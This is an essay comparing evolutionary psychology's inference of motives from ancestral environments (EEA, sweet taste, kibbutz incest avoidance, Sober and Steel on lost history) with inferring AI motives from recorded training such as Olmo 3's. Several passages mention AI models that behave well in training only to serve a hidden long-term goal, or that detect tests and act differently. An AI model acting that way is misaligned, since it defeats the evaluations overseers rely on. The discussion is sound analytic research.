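# Unknown ancestral environments and recorded AI training: what each lets us infer about motives

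## How a motive is inferred from the process that produced it

Evolutionary psychology explains features of the human mind by the conditions under which natural selection shaped them. Evolutionary psychologists often infer motives from those conditions, arguing that people want certain things because ancestors who wanted them left more descendants. Nobody observed those conditions, and critics reply that too little evidence of them survives to support the conclusions. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question about the motives of the systems they build. Training also shapes an AI system's dispositions by favouring some behaviour over other behaviour, but the developer can store a record of the whole process, including every document and score. How far researchers can determine a system's motives from such a record is an open question.

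Here, "motive" and "goal" both mean a lasting state that makes a system act to bring something about across different situations. The definition covers both a hungry mouse and a language model, and it leaves open whether either feels anything.

### Natural selection, adaptation and by-product

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists variation, inheritance and selection as the three ingredients of Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection. Animals of one species differ, and parents pass some of the differences on to their young. Some of these inherited differences help their bearers leave more offspring. Where finches live mainly on nuts, birds whose beaks crack nuts well eat better and more of them live to breed, so such beaks become more common. The process has no foresight and works only on variants that happen to exist.

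A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that made some heritable variants reproduce more than others. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it promoted reproduction in past conditions, which biologists call its environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA). Evolution also leaves by-products, which are traits that came along with an adaptation but solved no problem themselves. The whiteness of bones is a by-product of their calcium, which presumably spread because it made them strong. To show that a trait is an adaptation, a researcher has to show that it fits some ancestral problem too precisely and reliably to be well explained by chance or as a side effect. Buss and colleagues treat this conclusion as a statement of probability.

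The human taste for sugar is a standard example. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) explains the general liking for sweetness by what it indicates in nature, which is calories and safety, since sweet things are rarely poisonous. Babies show pleasure at sweet tastes from birth, which is evidence that the liking is not merely learned. When food was scarce, people who ate ripe fruit whenever they found it did better than people who passed it by. Apart from honey, highly concentrated sweets entered the human diet only recently. Now that refined sugar is plentiful, the same appetite contributes to obesity and diabetes, as *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes.

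The harm that a taste for sugar does today does not count against explaining it as an adaptation. Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that to call a trait an adaptation is to make a claim about the past. That claim needs evidence about the past, and even for sugar, Buss and colleagues write that the taste "presumably" helped ancestors to survive.

### How a language model is made

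A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Current models have billions of them. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents every stage of training, and the data and code are public.

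Training starts with pretraining. The weights begin at random values. The program processes a batch of text and computes its probabilities for each next token, and its error is large wherever it gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. The training software then computes, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

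new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The software repeats this with each new batch. Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one of 50 or 100 billion tokens from long documents. A run's random seed is the number that fixes its initial weights and the order of its data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

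Pretraining produces a program that continues text. Developers then train it to answer questions with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token method as pretraining. Many follow this with preference tuning on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.

In reinforcement learning, the last main stage, the model writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more probable. According to *OLMo-Detect*, the score can come either from a reward model, a neural network that has learned from human or AI judgments to score outputs, or from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a sum is correct. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that, for Olmo 3, one process generates the answers and another computes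 the updates, and generation takes most of the time and energy.

Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, and the later stages, together called post-training, took about nine. Post-training matters more than its length suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation when models are used.

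Natural selection has to wait for a useful mutation to appear in some individual, whereas in AI training the gradient gives a direction of change for every weight at every step. The similarity that bears on motives is that reinforcement learning and natural selection both respond to what a system does and preserve whatever inside it produced the behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* quotes the field's founders, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, as saying that selection can favour only mechanisms that produce behaviour, not behaviour itself.

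### Why anyone reasons from origins

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A mouse that drinks sugar water may be after the sweetness or the energy. Fruit and honey supply both, so watching it feed in the wild would not show which. Artificial sweeteners make it possible to test this because they taste sweet but supply little or no energy. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, note that mice without taste receptors can still tell sugar from sweetener. They traced the preference for sugar to cells in the lining of the duodenum, the first stretch of the small intestine, which signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. When they silenced these cells with light, the nerve stopped responding to sugar in the gut. In experiments that *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reviews, silencing the nerve pathway kept mice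 from developing a preference for sugar but left their inborn attraction to sweetness intact. The mouse therefore has two drives, which nearly always led to the same food in its ancestral diet.

The same ambiguity arises with AI systems. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on an online forum, describes three competing predictions about the motives that reinforcement learning produces. A powerful system might pursue reward for its own sake. It might acquire a set of habits that each apply in particular contexts. Or it might have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behave well in training because that serves the goal. All three systems would earn high reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that systems that behave identically in training can behave in radically different ways once people use them, depending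 on their motives.

Knowing a system's origin may help to choose among such rival motives. Symons uses it to rule out a general striving to reproduce. He argues that selection instead built into the human mind a collection of narrower appetites that used to lead to offspring, and he notes that people in industrial societies could afford many children but consciously choose to have few. Knowing the origin can also show what to test. If sweetness and calories came together throughout a species' past, for example, the informative experiment is to offer a food with only one of them.

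Reasoning from origins is only one way to study an AI's motives. Developers can also test a model in thousands of invented situations and inspect its every weight and intermediate calculation. However, some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the related worry that training may improve a model's test results without changing its underlying drives. Inspecting the model yields numbers, and somebody still has to work out what they do. The question here is what knowledge of the training history adds to these methods.

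### From traces to history, and from history to motive

To infer a motive from its origins, a researcher first reconstructs the history from whatever traces survive, then works out which motive that history would have produced. *Differentiated adaptive evolution, episodic relaxation of selective constraints, and pseudogenization*, a study of primate taste genes, takes both steps. To reconstruct the history, it compares a gene for the sweet receptor across species and estimates, for each lineage, the ratio of mutations that alter the protein to mutations that do not, adjusted for how often each kind can arise. A ratio well above 1 suggests that selection favoured the alterations. The ratio for gibbons was about 11.9, and the paper concludes that selection had acted on their sense of sweetness. It then links this history to an appetite, noting that gibbons live largely on fruit and that captive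 gibbons offered ten kinds of fruit preferred those richest in carbohydrate. Both steps are uncertain, and the argument uses present-day diets in place of past diets that nobody recorded.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cosmides and Tooby's procedure in six stages. In the first four, researchers model the problems that ancestors faced, work out how those problems would have appeared in ancestral surroundings, specify what information a mind would have had to process, and propose a mechanism that could do it. In the last two, they rule out other explanations and check whether living people have the mechanism. Evolutionary psychologists therefore test their subjects too, and use the history mainly to decide what to look for.

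A developer who has kept the training logs already has most of an AI's history. Outsiders often know less of it, because many companies publish a model's weights but not its training data. Both still have to infer the motive from the history.

### What a complete record can remove

Information theory gives an exact way to separate the two steps. It measures uncertainty in bits: add up −p log₂ p over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty and a settled question carries none. For a motive, a history and a set of surviving traces, the following always holds:

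uncertainty about the motive, given the traces = information the history adds about the motive + uncertainty left once the history is known too

In symbols, U(M | T) = I(M; H | T) + U(M | H, T), where U is uncertainty, I is information, M is the motive, H is the history and T is the traces. The identity follows from the definitions, so people can dispute only the sizes of the terms. A complete record supplies H, which removes the first term on the right and leaves the second unchanged.

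Suppose two histories are equally likely, and a system can end up with motive A or motive B. One history produces A with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.1. A and B are equally likely to someone who does not know which history occurred, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If they learn the history from a record, the uncertainty falls to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The table gives results for other values of the two probabilities.

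| Chance of motive A under history 1 | Chance of motive A under history 2 | Bits before the record | Bits after | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

When both histories yield A with probability 0.5, the record removes no uncertainty about the motive, however detailed it is. In the last row, which bears on human evolution, the record also doesn't help, but there the reason is that both histories point to A. Showing that the ancestral past can't be recovered therefore doesn't show that the motive can't be inferred, because every plausible past might have led to the same motive. For example, human ancestors would have evolved a liking for sweetness whether they ate more figs or more berries.

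The identity holds on average, so a particular record can leave people less sure of the motive than they were. Suppose the traces make one history 90 per cent likely, and that this history always yields motive A, while the unlikely one yields motive A or B with equal probability. Before the record is read, the probability of A is 0.95 and the uncertainty is about 0.29 bits. If the record then shows that the unlikely history occurred, the uncertainty rises to a full bit, even though the earlier confidence was reasonable given the traces.

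### Chance and ignorance in what is left

The 0.47 bits of uncertainty in the worked example could have two causes. The outcome of training may depend on chance, so that ten runs on the same data with different seeds would give nine models with motive A and one with motive B. Or all ten runs would give the same motive, and researchers are only 90 per cent confident that it is A because they do not fully understand how a training history produces a motive. Both kinds of uncertainty also arise with evolution, since a mutation may or may not have occurred in time, and biologists may be unsure which appetite a given set of pressures would favour.

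The two causes call for different remedies. Better theory would reduce the ignorance, and so would experiments in which researchers vary a learner's history and see what changes. Olmo 3's developers, for example, trained one base model in three separate ways, one for step-by-step reasoning, one for short conversational answers and one with reinforcement learning alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) used checkpoints from each of these, and from two other models with public training data, to track how post-training changed the models at each stage. Comparisons like these can show the effects of a difference in history, but researchers have to separate those effects from those of the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

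If one training run in ten ends in motive B by chance, even a developer who understands training perfectly has to examine a particular model to find out whether it has that motive.

The random seed blurs this division somewhat. A complete record includes the seed, so the chance it introduces is strictly part of the known history, and rerunning the same program with the same seed should in principle give nearly the same model. But nobody can predict a motive by looking at a seed. A person reasoning from the record therefore cannot tell chance from their own ignorance until someone repeats the training with other seeds and counts the outcomes. These counts measure one form of path dependence, the degree to which a result depends on the particular course of a process as well as on its inputs.

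## The environment of evolutionary adaptedness as a weighted composite of past conditions

For an evolved motive, the history H in the identity above is its EEA. Evolutionary psychologists and their critics have disagreed for decades about what that term covers. The most careful definition weights each past condition by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their reproduction. An unweighted list of past conditions would not show which ones shaped evolved motives, just as a list of an AI's training documents does not show which ones changed the model.

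### Bowlby's original term

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who studied the tie between children and their mothers, coined the phrase "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". In *Attachment and loss*, Bowlby (1969) argues that to call a structure adapted, one has to name the structure, the outcome it should attain and the environment in which it attains it. A small car may suit London streets because of its size, braking and turning circle, for example, but nobody can tell from this how it would do in the Sahara. For a machine, the relevant environment is the one its makers designed it for, while for a living system it is the one in which the system evolved, hence the word "evolutionary".

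Bowlby applied the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" to each system within an animal as well as to whole species. A cat's heart and blood vessels work within certain ranges of oxygen, pressure and temperature, and its maternal behaviour works within its own ranges of social and physical conditions.

For humans, however, he used the term for the environment of a whole period, the roughly two million years before agriculture, which he put at ten thousand years old, or 0.5 per cent of that time. To describe it, he drew on hunter-gatherer societies, archaeology and field studies of large ground-living primates. He inferred that early humans lived in groups of both sexes and all ages, and that predators such as leopards mainly caught individuals who were alone. A strong tie to the mother would have protected a child in such a setting. Later writers used the term in both ways, and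 much of the dispute comes from the second.

### The weights

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as "a statistical composite of the adaptation-relevant properties of the ancestral environments", weighted by their frequency and their consequences for fitness. They deny that it is a place, a habitat or a period. Fitness here means the average number of offspring left by animals of a given design.

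Tooby and Cosmides give no formula, but the simplest interpretation is to multiply how often people met a condition by how much each encounter affected their reproduction. If people met a hazard 300 times in a lifetime, and each encounter reduced their expected offspring by 0.01%, the total reduction was about 3%. A hazard they met only once, but which reduced their expected offspring by 5%, would have more weight.

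Selection favours a new variant only for the part of the total reproductive loss that it avoids. Hagen (2004), in *The Evolutionary Psychology FAQ*, allows for this by defining selection pressures as the changes that could have improved reproduction, whether or not the right mutation ever arose. Suppose a plant toxin damages the sperm of a grazing animal, and some enzyme could neutralise it. The toxin belongs to the animal's EEA even if no animal ever produces the enzyme. A second toxic plant in the same field does not belong if the animals never eat it. The table applies this to three hazards with invented numbers.

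| Hazard | Meetings per life | Cost of each | Total cost | Share a variant could avoid | Gain to the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled food | 300 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 90% | 0.027 |
| Snakebite | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.01 |
| Poisonous plant nobody eats | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Snakebite is more harmful than spoiled food, but in this example selection acts more strongly on the response to spoiled food. To work out what a past environment would have produced, a researcher therefore has to know which variants were available as well as which dangers were common.

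### Which conditions count, and from when

Tooby and Cosmides include in the composite only those properties of the environment that interacted with the organism's existing design. Symons gives the example of two primate species that evolved side by side in the same trees. They have different EEAs to the extent that they are adapted to different features of those trees, or to the same features in different ways. The composite can also include parts of the organism's own body. Hagen points out that blood and arteries are essential features of the heart's EEA.

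Each adaptation also has its own EEA, as Bowlby's remark about single systems implied. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, compare the eye with the disposition of human fathers to provide for their children. Natural light on land has stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, and anyone can still observe it away from artificial light. The social and foraging conditions that favoured paternal care are almost certainly less than two million years old.

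A trait's environment of evolutionary adaptedness includes conditions after the trait has spread to the whole species. Mutations continue to damage the genes behind the trait, and it lasts only if individuals with damaged copies leave fewer offspring. Biologists call this stabilising selection. Some cave-dwelling fish have lost their sight because, in the dark, the mutations that damaged it did not reduce the number of offspring they left. So although eyes are far older than humans, human eyes have their present form partly because our recent ancestors lived in sunlight.

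Writers disagree about how far back to look, so two researchers could accept the same definition of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness and average over quite different periods. Hagen counts selection over roughly the last 1,000 to 10,000 generations, which he converts to 20,000 to 200,000 years. Tooby and Cosmides allow a different span for each adaptation, in proportion to its genetic complexity. When they weigh recent against earlier human evolution, they use 50,000 generations.

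### Children of the kibbutz

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the concept with Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where adults raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from infancy. When these children grew up, they showed little sexual interest in one another.

Tooby and Cosmides start from the general fact that inbreeding harms offspring. Close relatives often carry the same damaged genes, and a child who inherits two copies may be ill. They judge that, among ancestral foragers, the genetic harm and disease from inbreeding were serious, that small groups made mating between relatives a real possibility, and that children who grew up together were reliably kin. From these conditions they infer a mechanism that treats long intimacy in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens later attraction. In a kibbutz, unrelated children grow up together, so the mechanism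 leads them to avoid partners who would have been suitable.

This argument depends on only two facts about the ancestral world: how well shared childhood predicted kinship and how harmful inbreeding was. Tooby and Cosmides call the kibbutz nursery an environmental "mutation" because it changed a condition on which the incest-avoidance mechanism depends. They contrast their account with one that looks for some present advantage in avoiding one's nursery companions. They argue that a determined researcher could always find such an advantage by adding further circumstances to the story.

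The case is better as an illustration of the concept than as evidence that this mechanism exists. Other processes, such as disapproval by adults, might discourage romance within a nursery group. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare children who shared a nursery for different lengths of time or at different ages, since Tooby and Cosmides tie the effect to the early years.

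### The savannah, the niche and Irons's alternative

In popular accounts the EEA is usually the African savannah of the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 11,700 years ago. Laland (2002), in *Sense and Nonsense*, says people generally thought of it as the Pleistocene environment of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. *Ethnographic Analogies*, a textbook chapter from Boise State University, describes it as the climate, habitat and pressures in which a species first evolved. For humans it lists small foraging communities, pair bonds and cooler temperatures. Tooby and Cosmides have encouraged this reading. In 1990 they used "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human EEA, reasoning that nearly all human adaptations took their present form in that time. In 2015 they linked the term to the problems of hunter-gatherers, just before repeating that it does not refer to a particular place or time.

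The two ideas lead to different judgements about present-day foragers, who would still be in the EEA if it were a way of life. Symons denies that they are, because he judges novelty one feature at a time. He counts an environment as novel if at least one feature to which the species is adapted has moved outside its long-term range. He cites a report on the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men smoke, and some walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours to get tobacco and cannabis for the next twelve hours, and walk back the same day. Although the Efe hunt and gather in a forest, their environment is as novel as a city in this respect. Novelty is not always harmful. ProSocial World (2024) notes that many species cope badly with human changes to their surroundings, while others do so well that people call them pests.

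Hagen calls the EEA very similar to the ecological niche, which is roughly the set of conditions and resources a species lives by. But a niche usually describes how a whole species lives now, whereas an EEA describes the past conditions of one adaptation and gives more weight to those that affected reproduction more. Organisms also alter the conditions they live in. Animals dig burrows and spin webs, and plants change soil chemistry. Laland (2006) objects that standard evolutionary theory treats such changes as a product of evolution and not as part of the process. The composite can include them, since an ancestor's burrow was one of the conditions it lived in, as the weather was. But the composite then changes as the species evolves, so researchers cannot treat it as a fixed background.

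In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons proposed replacing the EEA with the "adaptively relevant environment", meaning the features of the environment that a mechanism must interact with to give a reproductive advantage. For the kibbutz mechanism, this would be a childhood spent mainly among relatives. The term does not suggest a date and makes it easy to see that a farming village might still supply everything a particular adaptation needs. It is close to what Tooby and Cosmides mean by the conditions of one adaptation. The main difference is that Irons's term covers what a mechanism needs to work, while theirs is a weighted summary of everything that selected for it.

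### Was the past too varied?

The anthropologist Paul Turke objected that talk of the EEA treats the past as a "featureless monolith". Tooby and Cosmides reply that a composite can describe any amount of variation. It might specify that the temperature averaged 31.2 degrees with a standard deviation of 8.1, or that shrikes were 17.6 per cent more likely to attack kangaroo rats under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon in a certain season. Hagen adds that a species can be adapted to conditions that cannot occur together, such as feast and famine. These replies answer Turke's objection to the definition, but the objection still applies to researchers who write as though all ancestors lived alike.

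During the Pleistocene, ice sheets advanced and retreated many times, and human ancestors spread through several kinds of habitat. Foley's *An Evolutionary and Chronological Framework for Human Social Behaviour* traces human social life through millions of years marked by eight key events, which leaves no single moment when human nature took shape. Hampton, in *Evolutionary Social Psychology, Natural History & the History of Ideas*, argues that the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, as the concept is used, does not fit what palaeontologists have found.

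A composite can describe a varied past if it keeps the pattern of the variation. Suppose that boldness raised a person's expected offspring by 0.02 in half of all generations and lowered it by 0.02 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would expect selection to do nothing. But if some cue, such as the number of predators nearby, showed which conditions held, selection could favour people who were bold only when boldness raised their expected offspring. Tooby and Cosmides describe such a conditional adaptation in the cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata*, in which an individual typically begins life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. A researcher can predict a rule of this kind only if the composite records which cues accompanied which effects on reproduction. If the trait evolved in stages, the composite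 also has to record the order of the conditions, since an early condition may have shaped the design on which later ones acted. The description gets longer as the past gets more varied.

### Selection since agriculture

Critics also point to evolution during the last 10,000 years. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning, but many people whose ancestors kept herds still produce it as adults. Tooby and Cosmides treat this as one of a few minor exceptions, because a single gene can spread quickly while a complex adaptation needs many genes to change. Under the composite definition, lactase persistence is not an exception, because it has its own EEA of life among milk animals.

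A standard approximation in population genetics is that a favourable gene that starts as one copy and escapes early loss by chance takes about 2 ln(2N) / s generations to reach nearly everyone, where N is the size of the breeding population and s is the advantage that each copy gives. With N = 10,000 and the gains in the table above, the variant that helps with spoiled food would take about 730 generations and the one that helps with snakebite about 2,000, or roughly 15,000 and 40,000 years at 20 years a generation. To spread fully in the 500 generations since agriculture began, a gene would need an advantage of about 0.04. An advantage of about 0.02 would bring it to half of all copies in the same time.

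Turke asked why the last 500 generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides answer that they don't, but that the proper comparison is with the last 50,000, which matter 100 times as much. That ratio counts every generation equally, whereas their own definition of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness weights conditions by their effect on fitness. If new diseases and diets made selection ten times as strong after agriculture, the ratio would fall to about ten. A new motive built from many genes would still be unlikely to arise in 500 generations, but a change in the strength of an old one, such as a taste for alcohol or a tendency to anxiety, might need only a few genes.

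### Whether anyone can fill it in

These replies protect the definition by making it more general, but a more general definition constrains researchers less. Any finding about the past fits it, because the finding becomes part of the composite. Researchers can be wrong only about what the composite for a particular trait contains.

To make such a claim, a researcher has to decide what the trait is for. According to *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology*, settling such questions seems to require detailed information about the EEA. One difficulty is the disjunction problem. A mechanism may respond to several things that occurred together, as calories and safety did in sweet food, and could be an adaptation for finding any of them. Another is the grain problem, which is how finely to divide a task. Choosing a mate might be one adaptive problem, or judging a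 partner's age and judging the texture of their skin might be separate ones. Each choice yields a different composite, with different frequencies and fitness losses, and the definition does not determine which is right.

Some hypotheses require more knowledge of the past than others. The kibbutz explanation requires a few quantities, such as the share of childhood companions who were siblings and the harm done by inbreeding. An explanation of the desire for status would require the reproductive effects of rank in many kinds of group over a long and uncertain period. Tooby and Cosmides list much that is known about ancestral life, including that people nursed their young, feared predators, often lived in bands of 20 to 150 and rarely saw more than 1,000 people at once. These facts mostly establish that a condition existed. Weighting it also requires knowing how often it occurred and how much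 harm it did, and researchers may lack the evidence to find out. Tooby and Cosmides reply that certainty is unnecessary, because a probable feature of the past is enough to suggest an experiment on living people. This reply supports using the composite to generate hypotheses, which then need support from the experiments.

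## What can and cannot be recovered about ancestral selection pressures

Several critics argue that nobody can now find out which past selection pressure produced a mental trait, whatever experiments on living people show. The best known are the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the philosophers David Buller, Robert Richardson and Subrena Smith. They disagree about which missing fact matters most, and replies to them are more convincing against some of their arguments than others.

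### Lewontin on the missing evidence

Lewontin argued in 1998 that some questions about the evolution of the mind are unanswerable, and Downes sets out Lewontin's reasoning in *Evolution of Mind(s)*. Anyone who explains linguistic ability by natural selection has to show that our remote ancestors differed in that ability, that they inherited the differences, and that the more able left more offspring because of it. For other traits, biologists can do this by breeding animals, comparing related species and studying fossils. But breeding experiments on humans would be unethical, and comparing species helps less because our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about seven million years ago. Fossils preserve hardly any evidence of how our ancestors thought.

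The evolutionary biologist George Williams doubted that selection had ever favoured advanced intelligence directly. He suggested that it was a by-product of the ability to understand simple spoken instructions early in life, such as a warning about a fire. On Lewontin's reasoning, by-product explanations still need evidence of selection. Someone who calls language a by-product of a large brain, for example, has to show that large brains gave their owners an advantage. *Can we know the evolution of human cognition?* (2012) quotes Lewontin's conclusion, "we cannot know. Tough luck". Downes is less pessimistic. He thinks much evolutionary work on the mind is better than speculation, and that Lewontin's standard is a useful guard against the rest.

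Biologists do not meet this demand for most organs either. Hagen notes in *Controversies surrounding evolutionary psychology* that anatomists worked out what hearts and lungs do with almost no help from evolutionary theory. They relied on the close fit between a structure and a task, and were not expected to provide the birth rates of ancestral animals with slightly worse hearts.

Hagen also treats fossil antlers and large canine teeth as evidence that an animal was disposed to fight, since they would otherwise be useless to it. This inference works only for motives that require special anatomy. A desire for status does not, so Lewontin is right that fossils do not help with motives of that kind.

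### How quickly a lineage loses its past

In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) use two theorems from probability theory to examine how much can be inferred about a lineage's earlier states from its present state. The first concerns a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states with constant probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other and the next state depends only on the present one. Under a further technical condition, the information that the system's present state gives about its past shrinks exponentially towards zero as time passes. The second applies to any chain of causes in which each link affects later ones only through the next. In such a chain, the last link never gives more information about the first than a middle link does.

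The simplest case is a trait with two forms, coded +1 and −1, in a lineage that switches form with probability δ in each generation. If the form is +1 now, its expected value one generation later is (1 − δ) − δ, or 1 − 2δ. Every further generation multiplies this by the same factor, so after t generations:

correlation between past and present = (1 − 2δ)^t

| Switching chance per generation | After 1,000 generations | After 5,000 | After 50,000 |
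|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.9998 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

Consider a trait with a 0.001 chance of switching form each generation. A guess that an ancestor 1,000 generations ago (20,000 years, at 20 years a generation) had the same form as its living descendant is right about 57 per cent of the time. At 5,000 generations, the guess is practically no better than a coin toss. If a trait switches a hundred times more slowly, its present form is still good evidence of its form 5,000 generations ago.

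How much the present reveals about the past depends on the kind of evolution as well as the time elapsed. Sober and Steel consider a population of fixed size in which, at each moment, one individual copies itself and one dies. Every individual now has trait A. To measure how strongly this favours the hypothesis that A was once common over the hypothesis that it was once rare, they divide the probability of the present state under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. They mention a convention that counts a ratio of 8 as strong evidence.

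Suppose the population has 100 members, and the rival hypotheses are that 90 of them once had A and that 5 did. If neither trait had an advantage and there was no mutation, Sober and Steel's formula gives a ratio of 90/5, or 18. If members without A reproduced at 90 per cent of the rate of members with A, the ratio is only 2.4. If they reproduced at 110 per cent of that rate, the ratio is about 8,700.

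A favoured trait spreads from almost any starting point, so we can infer little about how common it used to be from the fact that everybody has it. This is awkward for evolutionary psychologists, because the traits that interest them are the favoured ones. An exception is selection that favours whichever trait is already in the majority, which preserves more information than chance does. A trait's design can still be evidence that selection favoured it, because the result concerns only how common the trait once was.

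Fossils do not remove the difficulty, because, as Sober and Steel note, a fossil may belong to an extinct cousin rather than an ancestor, physiology and behaviour rarely fossilise, and fossils themselves decay.

### When living relatives help

An ancestor's living descendants can together give more information about it than any one of them does. Suppose that every lineage splits into d branches at each step, and that a trait switches with probability δ along each branch. Each branch then multiplies the correlation between the ancestor's trait and a descendant's by 1 − 2δ. When this correlation is weak, the information from one descendant is proportional to its square, so each step multiplies the total information by roughly d(1 − 2δ)². *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* (2020) proves that if this number is greater than 1, researchers can infer the ancestor's state better than by guessing,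 however many steps have passed. With two branches at each split, this holds if the trait switches on up to about 14 per cent of branches.

Real lineages split at irregular times. *Majority rule has transition ratio 4 on Yule trees* (2014) shows that if lineages split at random less than four times as often as the trait changes, no method stays reliably better than guessing as the tree grows older, even if the whole tree is known. The threshold is 4 because, if the trait changes at rate m, the squared correlation between an ancestor's trait and a descendant's shrinks in proportion to e^(−4mt) over time t, while the number of lineages grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the rate of splitting. One common method, which picks the ancestral state that requires the fewest changes on the tree, needs faster splitting. *Inferring ancestral sequences in taxon-rich phylogenies* (2010) finds that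 it works on large trees once lineages split six times as fast as the trait changes.

To recover the ancestral state of a trait that changes once in 1,000 generations, we would need lineages that split about every 250 generations, or 5,000 years at 20 years a generation. Humans are the only surviving species from the human branch of the last six million years, or 300,000 generations. A trait's correlation between a living chimpanzee and our common ancestor would exceed one half only if the trait changed less often than about once in 17 million years. Bonobos add little because they separated from chimpanzees long after both had separated from us, so the two species share most of their history.

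### What stayed the same

The formula also explains why the best reply to the sceptics works so well. It applies to any condition that can change, including features of the environment, and some of these have hardly changed. Hagen writes that the past "was much like the present." Physics and chemistry were the same. There were cliffs, rivers, pathogens, predators and poisonous animals, and people had parents, children and siblings. Women became pregnant and men did not, a fact that Hagen thinks underlies perhaps three-quarters or more of research in evolutionary psychology. For conditions like these, the switching chance is practically zero, so the present is excellent evidence of the past.

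Hagen's earlier list of answers to common questions also describes ways the past differed from the present: populations were much sparser, most societies were very probably built around kin, and many more children died. He derives predictions from these facts. Children take more than a dozen years to mature, so if half were likely to die, parents who directed their care to those most likely to survive would have left more descendants. Men could be less sure than women that a child was theirs, so they should have favoured children likely to be their own. Hagen reports considerable support for both predictions, in humans and in other animals.

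### Buller on pressures that depend on the mind

Hagen's facts are certain partly because they are general, and Buller argues in Scientific American's *Four Fallacies of Pop Evolutionary Psychology* that general facts are of little use for explaining a particular mind. Ancestral humans certainly had to persuade mates to choose them, but so do male bowerbirds, which build decorated bowers, male hangingflies, which offer captured prey, and male sedge warblers, which sing a wide range of songs. To predict a human motive, researchers need to know what ancestral mates looked for, and fossils preserve almost no evidence of social life. Living foragers do not settle the question, because their ways of life differ considerably even in the parts of Africa where early humans lived.

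Buller adds an argument he credits to Lewontin. A woodpecker and a thrush may live around the same tree, but the woodpecker's adaptive problem includes the bark, while the thrush's includes the stones on the ground, which it uses to break snail shells. A complete list of what is around the tree would not show which features exerted selection on which bird, because that depends on what each bird already did. Similarly, the motives and perceptions of early humans determined which parts of their surroundings affected their reproduction. Researchers would need to know something about the ancestral mind before they could list the pressures that shaped it, and Buller says they lack that knowledge.

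He is right that listing an animal's surroundings does not identify the selection pressures on it, and Tooby and Cosmides's weighted composite already allows for this by counting only conditions that interacted with the organism's design. But some conditions affect reproduction whatever an animal notices or wants. Malaria, for example, kills people whether or not they notice mosquitoes. His argument applies most strongly to social pressures, where the environment is the behaviour of other minds.

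The premise that nobody knows anything about ancestral psychology is also too strong, given the evidence in Buller's own article. He cites the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that humans inherited from earlier animals. Care, Panic and Play date from early primates, while Fear, Rage, Seeking and Lust are older than the mammals. Because chimpanzees and bonobos are highly promiscuous, Buller also infers that our lineage began its separate history with a mechanism of lust suited to promiscuous mating. Researchers who accept these inferences can start from a partly known mind, work out some of the pressures on it, and use those to infer the next change. Errors would accumulate with each step, so the procedure is more credible for motives shared with other primates than for uniquely human ones.

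Evolutionary psychologists can also object that Buller is confident about what a bower is for, although nobody observed ancestral bowerbirds. His answer is that biologists can compare several living species of bowerbird and experiment on them.

### Richardson on the ordinary standard of proof

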